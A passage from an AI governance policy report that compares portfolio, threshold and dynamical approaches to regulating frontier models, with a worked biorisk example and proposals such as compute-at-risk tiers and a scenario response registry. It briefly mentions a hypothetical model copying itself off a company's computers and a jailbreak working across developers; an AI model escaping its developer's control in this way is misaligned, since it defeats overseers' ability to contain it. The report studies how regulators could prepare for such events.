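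One company's restraint can also spread to others. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practices. When he announced in September that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, as Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind, so this is only weak evidence that rivals would copy a long delay.

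### How to tell whether a delay made a lasting difference

Nobody has shown that a delay has changed the path of AI development. Even the size of Anthropic's delay is hard to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders saw neither the original November date nor any record of what the company would otherwise have done. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, lends its account some support, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

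An earlier delay provides slightly more evidence, though only about how a company can lose ground by waiting. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. That doesn't establish that anyone became safer in the long run.

A later launch date wouldn't show that a pause changed where AI development ends up, and the delay itself may shrink. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that resumes after a six-week pause has about 17% more of it than when it stopped and can make up some of the lost time. The delay from OpenAI's September pause could shrink in the same way.

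Comparing models of equal capability would give better evidence. If Anthropic used the six weeks well, its next model should misbehave less, and be harder to steal, than the model it would have trained in November. Researchers can't test that November model because it was never trained, but they could train smaller models with and without the extra safety work. They could also compare models with the same scores from companies that waited and companies that didn't, though the companies would differ in other ways too. Embedded evaluators could record the planned dates in advance and choose the tests before they see the results.

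The difference would also have to last into later generations of models. A better training method might carry over to every future model, while a fix to one piece of software helps only until the company replaces it. If evaluators repeated the comparison after delays of different lengths, they could start to estimate how much risk a month of preparation removes. At present, Gan can only infer this from other people's judgements.

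## Do the three frameworks lead to different decisions, and can they be combined?

The three frameworks can lead regulators to different decisions in the same case, both about whether to delay a model and about how to use the time if they do.

### One case under each framework

Suppose a company has finished a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. Officials have agreed to treat a model as dangerous if its true score on a test is 100 or more. This one scored 96, and the test has a standard error of 5 points. A rival company is two months behind. The regulator can hold back the release and has money for two of four measures.

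| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Test the misuse filters on the company's service | Cuts the risk through that service by three-quarters |
| Inspect the company's security | Cuts the risk through a stolen copy by three-quarters |
| Inspect the rival | Cuts the risk through the rival's models by three-quarters |
| Screen DNA orders | Cuts the risk through all three routes by half |

If models like this one are dangerous, the annual risk of catastrophe without any of the measures is 6 in 10,000. The company's service accounts for 4 of the 6, a stolen copy for 1 and the rival's models for 1. All these numbers are invented.

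Officials who take a portfolio approach would compare the six possible pairs. The best is to test the filters and screen DNA orders, which leaves a risk of 1.5 in 10,000. The filter tests cut the service's share of the risk from 4 to 1 in 10,000, which brings the total to 3, and screening halves that. Testing the filters and inspecting either company comes next, at 2.25. The ambiguous score of 96 doesn't affect this ranking. Taken alone, it implies about a 21% chance that the true score is 100 or more, which lowers the risk for every pair in the same proportion. The score would matter if the regulator could spend the money on a different danger.

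Officials who take a threshold approach decide by the model's score and the burden of proof. As in the earlier example, the cut-off is about 92 if the company has to show that its model is safe, so this model has to wait until its filters are good enough. If the regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, the cut-off is about 108 and the company can go ahead. A more precise test could settle the matter. If the standard error were 2 points, a second score of 96 would clear the model even with the burden of proof on the company.

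Officials who take a dynamical approach would look at what happens after the delay. Suppose the filter tests take three months. Delaying the model that long avoids three months of risk through the company's service, a one-time reduction of 1 in 10,000. But the rival launches after two months. If half of the company's users, including would-be attackers, moved to the rival permanently, and the rival had no working filters, the annual risk through the rival would rise by 2 in 10,000, while the annual risk through the company's filtered service would fall by only 0.5 in 10,000. The net increase of 1.5 in 10,000 a year would cancel the benefit of the delay within eight months.

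They might also choose a different second measure. Suppose the risk through the rival's models grows by 0.25 in 10,000 every month as the rival gains customers. Screening DNA orders is still the better measure to combine with the filter tests at first, but inspecting the rival becomes better after a year. After two years, the two pairs have reduced total risk by the same amount.

All three approaches favour testing the filters. They conflict over the delay, and resolving that conflict requires knowing whether users would leave for good, or whether the rival would have to meet the same standard. They also conflict over the second measure, where the answer depends on how fast the risk through the rival grows and how many years the officials count. A more precise test of the model would settle neither conflict.

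| | Portfolio | Threshold | Dynamical |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials need to know | What extra spending on each measure achieves, and which measures fail together | How well the indicator tracks danger, how large its errors are, and how long the response takes | Which quantities matter, how they affect one another, and where they stand now |
| Typical failure | A large share of the budget goes to a measure that does little or does harm | The trigger comes too late, or someone rewrites it as the threshold gets close | The equations leave out something important |
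| How people would notice | Staged attacks get past several funded safeguards at once | Better tests of an old model show that it had already crossed | Events leave the range that the model predicted |

### Testing each mix in many futures

The portfolio calculation used one best guess for each number. Robust decision making instead starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. Analysts and officials agree on goals, options and uncertainties, then run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, revise the plan, and run the model again.

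Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe how a southern California water agency used the method. They tested the agency's 25-year plan in 200 futures, and in about 120 it cost at least 20% more than expected, which they counted as failure. Nearly all the failures came from three conditions occurring together: much less rain, less of it reaching the groundwater, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water.

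The agency then considered keeping the same plan but comparing supply with demand every five years and acting if the gap grew too large. That cut the failures to about 30. Immediately starting some extra recycling and water storage cut them to 25. Adopting every available improvement at the start would have removed almost all the failures without any later revision, but would have been much harder to carry out.

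The method can also show which disagreements matter. When the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government agencies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about how much Congress would pay those owners.

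The AI case is small enough to work through by hand. The risk through the company's service stays at 4, but the risk through theft and the risk through the rival can each be 1 or 4. DNA screening can stop either 20% or 70% of the danger. Together, these three uncertainties give eight possible futures. A pair of measures fails if the remaining risk is above 4 in 10,000.

| Pair | Futures in which it fails | Highest remaining risk |
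|---|---|---|
| Filter tests and DNA screening | 3 of 8 | 7.2 |
| Filter tests and company security | 4 of 8 | 6.0 |
| Filter tests and rival inspections | 4 of 8 | 6.0 |
| DNA screening and company security | 4 of 8 | 7.2 |
| DNA screening and rival inspections | 4 of 8 | 7.2 |
| Company security and rival inspections | 8 of 8 | 6.0 |

The original choice, filter tests and DNA screening, still fails least often. But officials who cared most about the worst case would prefer to pair the filter tests with one of the inspections. The method doesn't determine which pair they should choose. Like Chakraborty's percentages, 3 in 8 is a count of cases, not a probability.

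Knowing when a pair of measures fails is more useful than knowing how often. Filter tests and DNA screening fail only when screening works badly and at least one of the other routes is at 4. The regulator can start with that pair, send fake orders to DNA companies to see how many they catch, and watch the other two routes. If screening is weak and one route is at 4, the regulator moves the screening money to inspections of that route. The plan then fails in only one future, where screening is weak and both routes are at 4. No pair of measures succeeds there, but three measures would, which also gives the regulator a specific reason to ask for a larger budget.

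### Deciding when to switch

The revised plan works only if the regulator switches in time. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that Dutch water planners helped develop, addresses when to switch. Planners work out when each measure will stop meeting the goal, which they call its tipping point. They then subtract the time needed to set up the next measure, which gives the latest time they can decide to switch.

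Suppose the fake orders show that screening stops only 20% of the danger. The risk through theft is 1, and the risk through the rival starts at 1 and grows by 0.25 a month. Three pairs keep the total at or below 4 for a while, and the others exceed 4 immediately.

| Pair | Meets the goal until |
|---|---|
| Filter tests and company security | Month 7 |
| Filter tests and DNA screening | Month 8 |
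| Filter tests and rival inspections | Month 28 |

The last pair seems the best starting point if the regulator can use it immediately. Suppose instead that the regulator needs five months to get legal authority and train inspectors. Filter tests alone would keep the risk low enough for only four months, so it needs screening to cover the gap. It can start with both and decide about the rival by month 3, five months before filter tests and screening stop being enough. Preparing the inspections while still paying for the first two measures would cost some extra money.

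At month 3, the risk through the rival has reached only 1.75, and there may be little visible harm. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of signpost that help here. Some track outside conditions, such as sea level or, in this case, the rival's computing power and number of users. Others track whether the plan is meeting its goals, through measures such as flood damage or, in this case, recorded attempts at misuse. The first kind usually gives an earlier warning, but the second tends to be more convincing because it is closer to what people care about.

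A signpost has to be measurable, timely, reliable, convincing, and connected to an institution that can act on it. An AI company's private test scores might be timely but do badly on the last criterion if the regulator never sees them.

A weak signal can justify a small step. The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood defences and water supply, responded to signs of faster sea-level rise by commissioning research before it changed its plan. An AI regulator could similarly draft the legal powers for inspections when the rival buys more chips, and start the inspections only when the rival's models improve.

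The deadline for deciding depends on the pace of progress. If the risk through the rival grew by 0.5 a month instead, the first pair would stop being enough in month 4, and a five-month response would be too late even if it began on the day of release. The regulator should start to prepare when this risk reaches 3 − 5*g*, where *g* is its monthly growth. That is 1.75 at the original rate and 0.5 at the faster one, so a trigger fixed at 1.75 would be far too high if progress sped up.

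### Bank rules for AI companies

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes making such adjustments routine by adapting Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Under Basel III, a bank with riskier assets needs more capital to absorb losses, and regulators can raise the requirement during a lending boom. Mehta's scheme would apply to the models that AI companies use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and are subject to few rules. Instead of holding more capital, a company with a riskier model would have to meet requirements for more testing, tighter isolation and slower expansion.

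Three measurements would set the requirement. "Effective compute-at-risk" is meant to capture how much damage a misaligned model could do:

*C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is training compute. *A* is how autonomously the model can act, and *R* is how many systems and users it can reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The second measurement is the number of hours experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent experts and for those with fuller access. The third is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

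Mehta considers a hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With best estimates of 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, its compute-at-risk is 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the regulator uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. That gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the strictest tier, so companies have a reason to disclose more.

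Weighting test hours also gives developers a reason to allow outside testers more access. Experts have spent 1,680 hours testing this model, but most worked for the company, so their hours count for less and the weighted total is 588, short of the required 1,000. Fully independent testers with complete access could make up the difference in 412 hours. If they could only send the model ordinary requests, they would need 2,060. The model also scores 0.62 for consistent behaviour, below the required 0.75. It therefore loses its ability to change the company's production software until an independent audit, and the company can't give it more users or tools.

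Mehta proposes tying the requirements to a Capability Surge Index, so that they tighten when progress surges and relax when it slows. The index tracks how fast total compute-at-risk is growing across the most important companies, how often models cross danger thresholds, and how steeply scores are rising on standard tasks for AI agents. Officials would have to respond to the index in public, but could depart from it if they gave reasons. A dangerous test result could also tighten the rules for a model immediately, regardless of the index.

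This combines a threshold with a rough measure of where the industry is heading, and it would avoid the fixed-trigger problem in the example above. But its main input, compute-at-risk, could miss an industry-wide build-up, which the scheme is supposed to detect. Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry, so if every company's models became twice as autonomous in the same year, none of the scores would change. The other two inputs to the index would partly make up for this.

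The scheme also includes a reporting system in which company staff, outside researchers and government testers would send warnings to a central office. The office would pass these warnings to expert groups with prepared responses. It would also look for problems that affect more than one company, such as a jailbreak that works on models from two developers, which a single company would have difficulty spotting.

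### Acting early and staying flexible

Kolt and colleagues give a reason to tighten the rules before the evidence is complete. In a highly connected system, the harm from waiting can grow exponentially, while the cost of precautions grows roughly in proportion to how long they last. If a fault spreads to twice as many systems every week, a regulator that waits six weeks for a final report has 64 times as many faulty systems to deal with. Six weeks of extra safeguards cost about six times as much as one week. They would therefore let officials act on interim test results.

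This argument is good when applied to AI agents that run power grids or trade with one another, but weaker when applied to a model that works in isolation. Kolt and colleagues accept this and treat the degree of connection as central to the decision. Some measures stop working if officials wait, as border closures do once an epidemic has spread. In a pathway, such a measure has a last useful date as well as a set-up time.

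Their advice on flexibility fits less easily with fixed triggers. They compared four official AI frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and found that each can change but none specifies what information would cause a change. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't cover every situation and open standards leave room for judgement.

That is true of the response, but without an agreed trigger, officials can postpone a decision indefinitely. A sensible compromise, much like Mehta's index, would be to fix in advance which event forces a public review but leave the review's outcome open.

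*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* adds that regulators should treat new rules as provisional and judge them by their effect on the whole system. In the example, the company could pass every filter test while misuse through the rival kept rising. A regulator that checked only whether the company followed the rules would think its plan was working.

### Writing down the response in advance

The regulator in the example didn't know whether the rival would also wait. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a way to find out before a crisis. A public authority would keep a "Scenario Response Registry", with a library of possible emergencies. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do, what would trigger it, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the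 plans for gaps and conflicts, and everyone would practise them.

The library would cover cases that fall between existing categories. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself off a company's computers but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how serious the situation is.

The proposal is based on the claim that AI safety policy concentrates on prevention, such as tests and limits on release, and neglects what happens when prevention fails. Mengesha supports this with a reading of the literature, not a count of policies. The claim is consistent with the MIT database of mitigations, where testing and auditing is the largest group. OpenAI's system for cutting off a model within 35 seconds shows that companies do prepare some responses, but it gives rivals and cloud providers no guidance on their own responses. Mengesha argues that additional effort may achieve more outside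 prevention, but doesn't call for less prevention and thinks it still matters most for the worst risks.

A registry could also make companies less reluctant to restrain themselves, because the filed plans would show each company what the others intended to do near the threshold. The plans wouldn't show where the threshold is, though, and Mengesha cites climate experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which cooperation collapsed when nobody knew its location.

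Companies might file promises they don't mean to keep. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act. The bond would have to be large. If a company stood to gain $500 million by breaking a promise, and the authority had an even chance of proving the breach, only a bond above $1 billion would make keeping the promise more profitable.

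### Bringing robust decision making to AI

Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, proposes building software to do the kind of analysis done by hand in the eight-future example. An open model would generate tens of thousands of futures, and policy organisations would adapt it to test their own plans. The futures would include specific shocks, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The blockade's effect on AI would depend on whether the island's chip factories survived, how many chips the United States had in stock, and whether the Dutch government restricted exports of chipmaking machines.

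Drescher's main argument is that chances to pass a law can be sudden and brief, and that an organisation is able to use such chances if it has already worked out its proposal and its contacts. Drescher suggests either releasing free software or setting up a consultancy that would also run workshops. The consultancy would cost more but could find out what policy organisations need. Drescher advises anyone who takes up the idea to check first that those organisations have the time and interest to use it.

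Other proposals have the same aim but don't use simulations. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritise measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and that keep the country's later options open. They propose making the AI industry more resilient and countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons, but not restricting the pace of progress. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* also argues that governments shouldn't depend on any single forecast of AI progress to 2030.

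### Would the combination work?

The most serious practical problem is that signposts may appear too late. Drescher notes that when everyone has an incentive to keep information secret, a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to act. EleutherAI's three-zone warning scheme has a similar problem.

Preparing the response in advance lets the regulator decide later, as it does with any trigger. If inspections took one month to start instead of five, the regulator in the example could wait until month 7 to decide, or until month 3 if the rival's risk grew twice as fast. But preparation costs money, and a regulator that prepares for many futures will never use most of what it prepares.

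A shared model could also make several organisations fail together, because they would all miss whatever it left out. Drescher recognises this but thinks the benefits are greater, especially if the organisations deliberately coordinate their plans. Coordination helps with dangers that somebody has thought of, but it can't reveal something they have all left out. Independent models would be better protection, and RAND's 2025 paper on deep uncertainty makes using multiple models central to the approach. But independent models would cost more, and the organisations would have to resist copying one another's assumptions.

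Drescher also worries that AI companies could use an open model to predict what safety groups will do and reach officials before them. Keeping the model private would prevent this, but outsiders could no longer check it for mistakes.

Companies will also lobby to weaken any threshold that officials can adjust. This is a risk even in finance, where the rules are much older. Mehta points out that American regulators tightened their process for designating systemically important financial firms in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of the change in 2026.

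Mehta responds by proposing limits on how far anyone can manipulate the numbers. Banks that use their own models to measure risk can't reduce the result below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. AI companies would similarly have to publish a standard calculation next to their own, and auditors could check both. Officials would have to disclose private meetings with companies and wait before taking jobs there. These rules would make lobbying more visible, but they can't stop a government that openly prefers faster progress.

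Mehta is equally concerned that a government could use safety reports to spy on companies or punish ones it disliked. Mehta would limit what the reports contain, let companies challenge decisions in court, and make the scheme expire unless legislators renew it. The expiry rule conflicts with the previous aim, because every renewal would give companies another chance to end the scheme.

There is also no public evidence that any AI regulator runs such a system. In mid-2026, Mehta knew of no AI rules that tighten automatically when progress speeds up, and Drescher knew of nobody who used exploratory modelling in AI governance. Mehta's proposal would begin as a voluntary pilot because neither US agency it would rely on can require companies to report AI incidents.

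The Delta Programme shows that a government can run an adaptive plan with signposts, but its task is easier in two ways. Planners usually have years to respond to changes in sea level, whereas Mehta expects to update AI requirements over weeks or a few quarters. Measuring the sea also doesn't change how it behaves, while an AI company that expects stricter rules after a threshold might hide its progress or hurry to cross the threshold first.

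Mehta raises a harder objection, that ratios and tiers could make AI oversight look as rigorous as bank supervision without the conditions that make bank supervision work. AI capability doesn't appear on a balance sheet that auditors can check. Investors don't constantly reprice a company's safety as they do a bank's debt. And a central bank can lend to a failing bank, but no institution can do anything similar once a misaligned system has spread.

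Mehta replies that the numbers are a starting point for pilot exercises to test and correct. The planned exercises wouldn't fully do that. They would provide useful measurements of how quickly people sort warnings, adopt fixes and remove an intruder, but wouldn't show whether a model that scores 0.75 for consistent behaviour is safer than one that scores 0.62.

Mengesha replies to such doubts that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need practice. A basic registry would need only some scenarios, a few willing participants, a body to review their plans, and regular exercises. The argument is persuasive for the registry, which could be useful even if its scenarios were wrong in detail, provided nobody mistook a filed plan for real preparation. It is less persuasive for Mehta's scores, since an inaccurate score could lead a regulator to become less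 vigilant. Researchers could test the scores before anyone relied on them, by calculating the Capability Surge Index for past years and checking whether it would have risen before the break-ins of July 2026.
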